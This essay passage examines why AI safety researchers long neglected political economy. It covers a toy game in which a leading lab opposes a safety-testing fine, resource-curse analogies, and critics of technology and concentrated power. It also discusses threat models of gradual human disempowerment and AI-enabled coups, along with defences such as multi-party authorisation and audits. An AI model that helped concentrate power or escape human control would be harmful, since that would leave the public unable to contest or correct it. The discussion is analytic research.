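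Alexander responded to some of this the next day in a follow-up (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018). One challenge he called very appropriate was that public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politicians and officials as self-interested people, itself assumes a conflict between special interests. He had opened the original post by defending public choice theory against socialists, so he already knew of economics that studies who gains from a bad policy. He also conceded that Marxism began with a dry account of the incentives capitalists face. He cited his reader survey as evidence that the distinction was real, though he said no question had matched it well.

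Ngo (2018) disputed Alexander's judgement in *In defence of conflict theory* within weeks of Alexander's post, six years before he urged effective altruists to think more about society and politics. Five months after the post, the LessWrong essay *Some Remarks on the Nature of Political Conflict* described a "flurry of discussion" in the rationalist movement. Effective altruists used the terms too, and the EA Forum's page *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* mentions attempts to explain recent criticism of billionaires' philanthropy with the two terms.

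Alexander was one blogger, and his readers argued with him, so his post can't establish what most rationalists believed. But a reader of Critch's post on power dynamics similarly described the community as people who prefer to see political problems as mistakes. If that is roughly right, it helps explain why coordination failure became the community's favourite economic idea. It is a more sophisticated explanation of bad policy than ignorance because it doesn't require anyone to be stupid, and it doesn't require an enemy either. Everyone would be better off with the remedy, so whoever proposes it can claim to be on everyone's side. Someone who wanted to avoid political fights could study such problems comfortably, but would find it harder to study a remedy that makes a powerful group worse off.

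### Two laboratories and a fine

An invented example shows what a coordination analysis leaves out. Two AI laboratories each choose between thorough and quick safety testing. If both are thorough, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both are quick, each gets 2. If only one tests quickly, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

Each laboratory does better by testing quickly whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests thoroughly and 2 instead of 1 if the other tests quickly. Both therefore test quickly and get 2, although both could have had 3. If the government introduces a fine of 3 for quick testing, a laboratory that tests quickly on its own gets 1 instead of 4, and if both test quickly, each gets −1 instead of 2. Thorough testing is then better whatever the other does, so both laboratories choose it and neither pays the fine. Each gets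 3 instead of 2, so both should welcome the law.

Next, suppose one laboratory is ahead. It has more computing power and more customers, so it benefits from a fast race even when its rival also moves fast. The rival's payoffs don't change.

| Outcome for the laboratory | Rival | Rival with fine | Leader | Leader with fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test thoroughly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both test quickly | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
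| It alone tests quickly | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| It alone tests thoroughly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Without the fine, both still test quickly, and the leader gets 4 and the rival 2. With the fine, both test thoroughly and each gets 3. The law works as well as before, but it leaves the leader 1 worse off, so the leader will spend up to 1 to stop it, through lobbying, donations or threats to move abroad.

The rival can't buy the leader's consent to the law and still come out ahead. When the laboratories were equal, the fine raised their combined payoff from 4 to 6, but here the total is 6 with or without it, so the rival gains only as much as the leader loses. The case for the law now depends on people who aren't in the table, such as members of the public who would suffer if a badly tested system failed. They may have far more at stake in total than the leader, but there are millions of them, each with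 a small and uncertain interest, while the leader knows exactly how much it would lose.

A coordination analysis ends once it shows that the fine works. Political economy also covers why the leader would block the fine, what could overcome that opposition, and whether the leader will be even harder to overrule next year. The numbers don't prove anything about real companies, and a real laboratory might oppose a testing law because the law is bad. Still, OpenAI's president and investors helped to fund Leading the Future, so who pays to influence the rules is a practical question.

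### Revenue and the value of citizens

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays published that April, discusses this question at length. It starts from much the same idea as Kulveit and colleagues, that powerful organisations treat people well largely because they need them. Governments pay for schools partly because educated workers produce more to tax, and technology companies offer free meals and laundry because their engineers could work elsewhere.

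Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this need as it takes over the work. Large companies would begin by hiring fewer beginners, which is easier than firing anyone. The first mass layoffs would come when a recession or a bad quarter provided an excuse, and AI would then replace managers from the lowest level up. They accept that regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow this down. They answer the common objection that people will always want human teachers by saying that parents may well want them, but governments will have lost their economic reason to pay for schools.

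Drago and Laine also compare the situation to states that live on oil or minerals, but they examine in more detail than Kulveit and colleagues how such states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil tend to build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

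Drago and Laine don't think the threat of revolt will protect people from the effects of AI. A ruler who gives way under pressure still has no economic reason to care about his people and can go back to repression later. They also expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt much harder.

Drago and Laine see more hope in Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI has similar effects, a country's institutions before the money arrives will matter a great deal, and reform will be much harder once companies and officials depend on AI revenue.

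The argument also gives researchers something to measure. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when the accounts of ordinary rich countries begin to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. The sign is imperfect, since Norway would show it and Norwegians live very well, but governments publish the figures every year.

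On ownership, Drago and Laine predict that AI companies will collect a kind of rent from the whole economy. They mention that OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits so that, if its AI came to dominate the economy, profits above the cap would go to the world. By April 2025 the company was trying to remove that limit. This is a real example of the leading laboratory's problem with the fine, since OpenAI adopted the cap when little money was at stake and came under pressure to undo it once there was a lot.

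The theory behind this argument was old. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe many hundreds of books and articles over two decades on whether oil makes a state more autocratic, and count almost 4,000 citations of a 2001 study by Michael Ross. Safety researchers could have borrowed from this literature at any time since the field began. When Drago and Laine did so, their comparison did not depend on any new discovery about AI.

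One of the first LessWrong commenters on the series said it put far too much weight on slow economic effects. The commenter thought that if people lose control for some reason other than misaligned AI, the cause is more likely to be coups, propaganda or lobbying. One of the two authors replied that all of these become easier once people have lost their economic role, and that pressures which build up slowly can change states very quickly in a crisis, as happened in the world wars. He also complained that much basic discussion of alignment seems to treat only machine learning and consequentialist moral philosophy as relevant, and to dismiss economics, politics and history. His complaint is direct testimony of neglect from someone who tried to remedy it, but it overstates the neglect of economics, given how members received Critch's and Alexander's essays. Laine, posting as L Rudolf L (2025),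 also announced the series on the EA Forum, where one copy of the post shows 22 points.

### Keeping power contestable

In 2026 a LessWrong author who works on AI and democracy published a map of research on extreme power concentration. The author assumed that AI systems will do what their operators want, and asked what happens to everyone else. Owners can replace workers with AI, and capital ownership is much more concentrated than the ability to work. On this view it doesn't matter much whether the profits go to AI laboratories, chip makers or the businesses that use AI, because capital holders own all of them.

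The map uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People can often convert one kind into another, as when a businessman finances a politician. The author thought that economic power would be the hardest for technical researchers to do anything about, and that political power was the most important to defend because the other kinds turn into it and it can redistribute them.

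The treatment of coups is an example that combines coordination analysis with political economy. A coup is a coordination problem for the people attempting it. Each soldier and official has to guess whether the others will go along, and a would-be dictator fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems loyal to the dictator would remove that difficulty. Because coordination failure protects the public in this case, the author wanted to preserve it by requiring several parties to authorise important actions, building AI that puts the law above its operator's instructions, and using audits to make an attempted takeover visible.

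An EA Forum writer reached a similar conclusion from selectorate theory, the academic basis of the book Alexander's reader had recommended. According to the theory, a government's policies depend on how many supporters it needs to stay in power. If AI reduces that number, governments will serve a smaller group. The writer said effective altruists discuss extinction carefully but rarely address the political economy that makes it more or less likely.

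The map author estimated that perhaps a dozen people worked full time on extreme power concentration in 2026. The author wrote that most people seemed to agree it was a serious problem, but many weren't sure what to do about it. The author expected policy to matter more than technical work but focused on technical projects because their background was mostly technical. Somebody still has to adopt those projects, and a government or company that expects to gain from concentrated power has much the same reason to resist them as the leading laboratory has to resist the fine.

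## What critics of technology had already said about slow failure

Safety researchers who wanted a theory of power and ownership could have drawn on decades of work by political theorists and critics of the technology industry, who had explained how people lose control of large systems without anyone seizing it. Their arguments contain much of the later theory of gradual disempowerment, but most leave out its central step, in which AI does the work and institutions no longer need people's labour or consent.

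### People who adapt to their machines

The American political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977. Much of the book explains the ideas of earlier critics, especially the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, but Winner added a concept of his own, which he called "reverse adaptation". He thought that people in large technical systems often adjust their goals to fit the tools they already have, even though they like to think that they choose a goal first and then look for a tool.

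One of Winner's examples was American college entrance exams, which used multiple-choice questions that a computer could mark. Some final-year pupils spent most of their time practising for the exams. An official at the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam didn't require it. Similarly, when a researcher came to Winner's door to ask about the gas company, the form had room for his opinion of the employees' manners but not for his views on private ownership of utilities. Christiano's 2019 story, in which goals that people can measure displace the ones they can't, relies on the same mechanism.

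Winner also applied the idea to whole organisations. A large technical system is expensive and its parts depend on each other, so the people who run it try to prevent surprises by controlling whatever the system needs. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, he described how big firms escape the market by buying their suppliers, using their size to dictate prices, or signing long contracts. They also gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. When an organisation has finished the job it was set up to do, its leaders look for another one. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA proposed a space shuttle, colonies on asteroids and journeys to Mars.

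NASA's history also shows how far politicians could still resist such organisations. Congress had cut the agency's budget heavily since the mid-1960s, and in 1971 it stopped funding a supersonic airliner, which Winner also mentioned. He collected examples of organisations that got their way but did not estimate how often organisations failed to.

In the theory Winner took from Ellul, competition ultimately makes people adapt. People may keep an older way of working or living, but they will lose ground to those who give it up. Kulveit and colleagues make almost the same argument about firms that insist on human oversight. But Winner stressed that the systems he described had human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking" inside them. He compared the situation to a car whose driver has trouble steering and rejected the idea that nobody was at the wheel.

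### Tomatoes, castings and the atom bomb

Three years later, Winner (1980) asked in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* how a machine's design affects who has power. His most useful example is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. They also bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. The harvester cut harvesting costs by about $5 to $7 a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the total crop had grown. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

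Two scholars who studied the case found that the inventors had not meant to help big growers. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which public universities did research that suited large agricultural companies, which had the money to use the results. This is a slow structural failure on a small scale. Nobody planned it, and although the product became cheaper, thousands of people lost their livelihoods and their influence over the industry.

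Some owners do plan the political result. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory that produced worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who organised the union. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly assumes that firms will replace people because AI does the job better. McCormick's machines suggest that replacement could start before then, if an employer cares more about control than quality.

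Winner thought people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology. After that, they have invested in equipment and built habits around it, which makes the decision very hard to reverse. He compared such decisions to founding a state, because they can set the rules for generations.

He also discussed the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. He accepted this for the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country that owns one. He was less sure about railways and factories. Many large systems have central management, but it is hard to tell whether the machinery requires it or managers prefer it. He noticed that people who ask for more democracy there are often told, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". Practical necessity is then given more weight than other moral reasons. A government that required human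 review of important AI decisions could expect the same reply from the companies and agencies that had to comply.

### Five traps in a courtroom

By the late 2010s, computer scientists were trying to make automated decisions fair, often by adjusting a model until some statistic was equal across groups. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that this approach separates a system from the people and institutions around it, and they named five resulting mistakes. To illustrate all five, suppose a county buys software that scores each defendant's risk of rearrest before trial, and its developers have made the error rates equal for black and white defendants.

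1. The framing trap is leaving part of the system out of the model. The developers checked the scores, but a judge decides who goes to jail. If judges make exceptions mainly for white defendants, the results are unequal even though the scores are not. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online explanation of the traps, adds that several components can each seem fair and still be unfair in combination.
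2. The portability trap is moving a solution to a place where it doesn't fit. A neighbouring county may buy the same software, but if its police arrest people for different offences, the same score will mean something else there.
3. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole of a social idea. Equal error rates don't give a defendant the chance to see the evidence and challenge it. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, also argues that much of the research on fair algorithms ignores problems with the crime data underneath.
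4. The ripple effect trap is failing to see how the technology changes the institution. Judges may stop releasing anyone with a high score because they fear the blame if something goes wrong. Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, found that the scores don't remove human discretion and create many new places for it. Somebody has to decide, for example, which scores count as high.
5. The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best answer, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) puts it, "may not involve technology". If the county wanted fewer people in jail, it could have changed its bail rules without buying any software.

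Two of these mistakes are easy to find in early alignment research. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covered one system and its operators but left out rival firms and governments, which is the framing trap. The ripple effect trap is even closer to slow structural failure because it concerns what happens to an institution after the machine arrives. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the traps directly to AI safety and acknowledged that the field considered ripple effects "to some extent, but in a narrowly formal manner". A criticism of this kind was therefore available, in terms technical researchers could follow, nearly four years before the disempowerment paper.

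The traps are an incomplete theory of slow failure, though. Designers can use them to decide what to check, but not to predict which way an institution will change. A court might use risk scores to release more people or to detain more, and the ripple effect trap covers both. Winner's theory is less precise about any particular system, but it does predict that change will suit the people who run the largest systems.

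### Companies as runaway machines

In December 2017 two science-fiction writers compared companies to the kind of AI that safety researchers feared. One was Ted Chiang, whose essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI resembled a technology company that pursues growth and monopoly regardless of the effect on everyone else. In his view, both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing.

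In *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Charles Stross called companies old, slow AIs. He argued that companies make very different things but come to behave alike because they all need revenue to survive. AI safety researchers reason the same way when they say that AI systems with different final goals would all seek money and computing power.

D. Leggett also made an academic version of the argument in a 2021 paper that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. The paper appeared at AIES, the AI ethics conference. Leggett described corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose", which makes them much better than individual capitalists at earning a return. In many countries, corporations have some of the legal rights of people without the morality that restrains most people. In the United States, for example, they can pay for political activity. Where regulation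 is weak, a company can have a legal duty to do harm if this benefits its shareholders.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared AI with older institutions in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*. Markets reduce what millions of people know about supply and demand to prices, and bureaucracies reduce complicated lives to categories. Both allow societies to handle more information than any person could, and both can have cruel results that nobody in them intends. They thought large language models, which condense huge amounts of human writing, belonged to the same family. In their view, people have lived with powerful inhuman systems for centuries, and researchers should study how the new ones will change markets, bureaucracies and democracies.

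### Objections to the comparison

The main objection from the safety side is that companies are made of people. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, argues that companies have few of the abilities that would let one mistake in their goals kill everyone at once. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made the related point in 2018 that a company can do many jobs at the same time and pick the best idea its staff come up with, but, unlike a superintelligent AI, it can't have an idea that is beyond any human being.

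In *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander objected that Chiang's essay explained why people in Silicon Valley might fear AI without showing that the fear was mistaken. This is a fair criticism of Chiang, but it applies less to Stross and Leggett, whose arguments don't depend on anyone's psychology.

People inside a company can also refuse an order, resign or leak documents, which no part of a paperclip-making AI would do. Chiang had already partly answered this objection. He accepted that companies don't run themselves and that their managers are capable of insight, but he thought markets give managers little reason to use it. The history of the tobacco industry supports him, because the companies misled the public for decades even though their executives and scientists were as intelligent and human as anyone else.

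The reply is weaker against the claim about ability. Tobacco companies deceived customers and lobbied governments, but regulators and courts staffed by people of similar intelligence eventually held them to account. The comparison doesn't show that those institutions could do the same to an organisation that thought much faster than they did.

The safety side's objection may also be a reason to worry about slow failure. If companies are tolerable partly because they are no smarter than their employees and need their cooperation, a company that replaced its employees with AI would lose both limits while keeping its goal, money and legal rights. Alexander's 2016 essay on automated corporations, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, described how such companies might form self-sufficient parts of the economy. The two sides could have reached this conclusion together in 2018, but they were mostly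 arguing about whether AI or capitalism was the real danger.

### Who owns the machines and pays the researchers

Other critics focused on what technology companies own. Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google and co-founded the AI Now Institute, published *The Steep Cost of Capture* in 2021. She argued that the breakthroughs of the early 2010s depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few technology companies already had. University researchers who wanted to do the most admired work then needed those companies for access, funding or jobs. This dependence gives them a reason to avoid questions their sponsors would dislike, even if no sponsor interferes. She compared this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

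The AI Now Institute, which studies concentrated power in the technology industry, repeated this history in *Artificial Power* (2025). Around 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve existing methods just by using more data and computation, and the largest companies quickly hired the people who could do it. These companies' laboratories became dominant at the leading conferences. The field's preference for ever larger models therefore suits the firms that can afford them.

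*Artificial Power* extends the argument from research to the whole economy. At the start of 2023, new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to disrupt the market. Two years later the leading group was still small, and Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Amazon was backing Anthropic. Companies that rent out computing power can profit whichever AI product succeeds. They can also sell AI to customers who never asked for it, as Google did when it added AI features to its business office software and raised the price.

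The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* also recounts more than a decade of cases in banking, hiring and criminal justice in which the organisations that use AI gain power, while the people they judge find the decisions harder to understand or contest. It is a polemic and mostly collects harmful cases, so it can't show how typical they are. But it describes concretely how citizens gradually lose influence over institutions that continue to function.

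The Institute disagrees sharply with safety researchers about how good the technology is. It called AI a bubble, with fundamental flaws and no profitable use in sight, and noted that OpenAI had lost $5 billion yet was valued at $300 billion. AI companies' revenues have grown very quickly since then, though revenue alone doesn't show that their products are profitable. The Institute's argument about ownership holds whether or not the technology works well, but the disempowerment argument requires AI that can do nearly everything people are now paid to do.

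### The step that was missing

The table compares the arguments by mechanism. "Drift" means institutions or their goals move away from what people want, and "dependence" means people come to rely on a few firms or large systems. The last column shows the step that distinguishes gradual disempowerment.

| Argument | Drift | Concentrated power | Dependence | Labour and consent no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
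| *Autonomous Technology* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, people still run the systems |
| Winner, 1980 essay | Yes | Yes | Partly | Labour only, in one industry |
| Selbst and colleagues | Yes, through ripple effects | No | No | No |
| Chiang and Stross | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Farrell and Shalizi | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Whittaker | Yes, in research | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, workers lose bargaining power |
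| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The critics were often stronger on ownership than the disempowerment paper. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on power passing to a small group of people, and they ask readers to consider power passing to AI systems as well. They so say less about which companies would gain and how those companies might block a remedy. The rationalist community's own economic writing had the same gap.

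The critics had good reasons for leaving out the last step. In 1977 no machine could plausibly replace most office workers, let alone managers and officials. Later critics such as the AI Now Institute could imagine such a machine, but regarded companies' predictions of one as marketing. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do most human work has no reason to ask what a government would do when it no longer needed workers.

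Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, begins *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) with Winner's essay and argues that AI is a political technology even when it works exactly as its makers intend. He expects people who lose their economic importance to lose their political importance too, weakening liberal democracy. He notes that income taxes supplied 48% of the US government's revenue in 2023 and other payroll taxes 36%, so mass unemployment would reduce its income just as its costs rose.

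Butterick calls AI "inherently political" but mistakenly gives the tomato harvester as Winner's example of such a technology. Winner reserved that label for things like the atom bomb, and put the harvester with technologies that people could have designed or introduced differently. If AI is like the bomb, the only real choice is whether to build it, but if it is like the harvester, a government could still avoid the worst results by choosing who owns it and how people use it.

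Economists had published part of the missing step by 2018. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI able to copy itself and replace human workers could make basic necessities too expensive for people and leave them too weak to protect their property. In political science, M. MacInnes and others argued in a 2024 article, which Kulveit and colleagues also discuss, that competition between states can spread a technology that makes people worse off, because it favours unequal societies that are better at competing. The disempowerment paper's main achievement was to combine these ideas with a forecast of very capable AI.

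### Where the disempowerment paper got its ideas

A paper's bibliography is one way to test whether AI safety imported ideas from its critics. *Gradual Disempowerment* has 70 entries in its bibliography. The count below assigns each entry to one field based on its title, where it appeared and how the paper uses it.

Political economy here includes work on how states obtain revenue, obedience and capacity, or on who gains income and power from economic change. Technology studies includes work in history, media studies, law and political science on how a technology changes institutions or public life. AI ethics includes articles from ethics journals and conferences. AI safety includes work mainly about catastrophic or existential risk.

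| Field | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Political economy | 9 | 13% |
| Technology studies | 7 | 10% |
| AI ethics | 3 | 4% |
| AI safety and existential risk | 20 | 29% |
| Everything else, such as economics, business, statistics and cultural evolution | 31 | 44% |

Some of these works could be counted differently. Including two studies of how front-line officials use their discretion and one model of wages under automation would raise political economy to 12. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper on existential risks that accumulate slowly is in the safety group because of its subject, but she also works on AI ethics, and moving the paper there would raise that field to four. With all these changes, the three outside fields would have 23 works, about a third of the total.

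How Kulveit and colleagues use these works matters more than how many they cite. Six of the nine political economy works appear in their account of why states look after their citizens, and the paper's argument depends on them. Four of the seven technology studies works appear in a single sentence about how printing and web analytics changed the way culture spreads. Of the three AI ethics papers, they discuss only Leggett's. They cite the other two to support passing remarks about automated hiring and the complexity of law.

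The bibliography includes nothing by Winner, Selbst, Whittaker, Chiang, Stross, Farrell or Shalizi, and nothing from the AI Now Institute, although *Artificial Power* came out too late to be cited in January 2025. The paper does call for research on "complex socio-technical systems", a concept that Selbst and colleagues had used as the theoretical basis for their five traps.

Ideas from technology studies can also reach the AI safety field indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading journal of technology studies. The article argues that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose in the long run, even if any person or group can ignore the pressure for a while. Winner is a standard author in the debate over such limits. Dafoe later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has close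 ties to effective altruism, so at least one person had brought the subject from technology studies into the safety field's network.

A bibliography lists what authors chose to acknowledge. One of the six authors may have read Winner as a student and absorbed his ideas without citing him, and authors often add related work after they have settled their argument. The six may have left these critics out because they distrusted AI ethics. They may equally have never come across these critics, or have read them and found that they lacked the step about labour and consent. Asking the six what they had read, and when, would be a better test.

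The count weakens one version of the cultural explanation. The outside works that contributed most to the paper were about taxation, oil states and the origins of public institutions, and several date from before 1991. They came from political science, so distrust of AI ethics can't explain why safety researchers took so long to use them.

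## Mistrust between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

AI safety and AI ethics researchers quarrelled openly from 2020 to 2024, and their many public statements from those years are better evidence of distrust than a bibliography. Ethics scholars complained, among other things, that AI safety was helping a few companies gather power. Safety researchers who dismissed these critics may therefore have missed some useful ideas about institutions.

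### The charges against AI safety

The best-known critic is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google. She and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. By her account, Google fired her and one of her co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, because of it. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

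Gebru made her main attack on effective altruism in a Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. She argued that research priorities follow money. Donors who hoped for or feared artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can) had paid for companies, institutes and university courses. OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and the aim of building AGI that benefits everyone. Five years later it released GPT-3, which set off a race to build larger language models. In Gebru's view, money meant to make AI safe had ended up paying for systems that spread hateful text and disinformation and harmed marginalised people most.

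She also described how competition weakens safety rules. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of realistic computer-generated faces on social media. A new rival, Stability AI, called such measures "paternalistic", and OpenAI then lifted its restriction. Rationalists who had read Alexander or Critch would have recognised this as a coordination failure.

The funding links are real, but they don't show that the donors' beliefs caused the race. Large technology companies had commercial reasons to build language models whatever effective altruists thought.

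In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the paper "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors objected three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They wrote that the letter ignored harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and damaging public information, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

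The statement also explains how talk of "powerful digital minds" could help AI companies. Such talk exaggerates what the systems can do, so people trust them too readily. It also makes the machine look responsible for the results instead of the people who built it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell similarly complained that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

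The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The letter warned that AI would disrupt the economy and democracy, and DAIR accepted some of its proposals, such as watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic media. They disagreed mainly about how much choice societies have. The letter said that society needed to adapt to what was coming. The critics replied that the race was a set of decisions driven by profit, which governments could change through regulation.

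Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest charge in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of most of these movements look forward to technology that transforms human beings or spreads them through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

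According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that nobody can design a proper test of AGI's safety, because engineers test a product against its intended use and AGI has no defined use. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and they find the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and some of their prejudices among transhumanism's modern followers. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the people building AGI use the language of safety to avoid accountability while they centralise power.

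The engineering argument would hold even if the history were wrong. Nor does the history prove that the danger is imaginary, because someone can reject everything a eugenicist believed and still fear a machine that nobody can control. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't share these ideologies, but their description of the rationalist community has some basis. Transformer reports that LessWrong hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics" alongside alignment research.

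*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) contains interviews with Torres and three other contributors to the same issue of *First Monday*. Torres, who had spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety, said that profit explains half or less of the race to build AGI and that ideology explains the rest. The statement on the pause letter gave a much more structural account, blaming the profit motive. The TESCREAL paper is mostly a history of ideas and offers little theory of markets and states.

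Others in the interview explained why they thought existential risk was a distraction. Shazeda Ahmed, whose study of the AI safety community appeared in the same issue, said that politicians who spend time on speculative risks have less time for problems whose solutions they could test. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he asked which other views that money was crowding out. It is plausible that attention to existential risk displaces other concerns, but neither of them showed that it had led governments to neglect a present harm.

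### What safety researchers said about AI ethics

People often say that AI safety researchers complain that ethics scholars underrate what future AI could do, make proposals that are hard to formalize, and argue politically. Signed, first-hand statements of these complaints are much harder to find than the attacks by Gebru and her colleagues.

Safety researchers did state the view of future AI that the first complaint depends on. Richard Ngo wrote in 2020, in an introduction to the alignment problem that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks through which people keep control. Ngo didn't mention any disagreement with ethics scholars, but it is clear because DAIR dismissed such systems as imaginary.

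Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the second complaint the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. On this view, words like "justice" and "inclusivity" matter morally but don't tell an engineer what to change in a model. The paper cites "The uselessness of AI ethics", from the journal *AI and Ethics*, and a review of the problems companies have with responsible AI. Neither is AI safety research, and the first shows that people who publish on AI ethics can be just as impatient with the field.

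The third complaint appears mostly in comments by people who are not well known. When somebody posted Gebru's Wired article on the EA Forum and proposed a database of misinformation about effective altruism, a commenter called such articles "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces" that used "the language of wokeism". The commenter advised against the database, arguing that rebutting critics would waste time and put off thoughtful readers. Other readers seem to have agreed, since the post had a score of −5. This view may be one reason signed replies are scarce. Critch is a rare example of a named researcher who gives a first-hand account of his own resistance to such questions, but his account concerns his fellow students, not the AI ethics field.

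Scott Alexander argued that the distraction charge makes little sense if taken literally, because people can worry about two problems at once and attention to one often doesn't reduce attention to the other. A writer on the EA Forum thought he was being too generous and attributed the charge to a contest for status between two groups. The writer claimed that critics object to policies against extinction risk because supporting them would raise the standing of the people who proposed them. The writer is explaining an opponent's argument by the opponent's motive, as the TESCREAL paper also does.

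Some people in effective altruism wanted an alliance with AI ethics researchers. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, an EA Forum post, calls Gebru, Mitchell and others natural allies and says that Google's dismissal of the two women shows the danger of letting a few firms hold unaccountable power over technology. The post also reports that Gebru had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit", which made an alliance look unlikely.

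### What counts as a fair argument

Part of the quarrel was about how people should argue. Rationalists distinguish between decoupling norms and contextualising norms, terms that became popular after the blogger John Nerst used a similar distinction in 2018 to explain a dispute between the writer Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can ask listeners to judge a claim by itself, without considering who made it or how other people might use it. Under contextualising norms, listeners can expect the speaker to address those things, and a speaker who refuses looks careless or evasive.

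Suppose someone says that human extinction would be worse than any amount of unfair hiring. A listener who decouples asks whether this is true and will probably agree. A listener who contextualises asks why the speaker is comparing the two, who funds the speaker's research, and which projects will lose money if people accept the comparison. If a foundation is deciding what to fund, the consequences of the comparison are relevant, even though the first listener may think the second is changing the subject.

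A footnote in the pause letter caused a misunderstanding of this kind by listing eugenics among technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Someone who decouples would read this as a condemnation. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors, thinking of the actual victims of eugenics, objected that the letter made a practice with a long and harmful history sound hypothetical.

The distinction helps explain why each side thought the other was arguing unfairly. Gebru and Torres asked where the fear of AGI came from and whom it served, while Alexander asked whether the distraction argument was valid. The norm of avoiding politics pushed rationalists further towards decoupling, because Yudkowsky had taught them to distrust people who judge an argument by which side it helps.

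But safety supporters didn't apply the norm consistently. The commenter who dismissed Gebru's article for its "wokeism" judged it by its associations. A reader who decoupled properly would have rejected the claims about effective altruists' motives, if they were weak, and kept the example of OpenAI dropping a safeguard under pressure from a competitor.

### Attempts to bridge the gap

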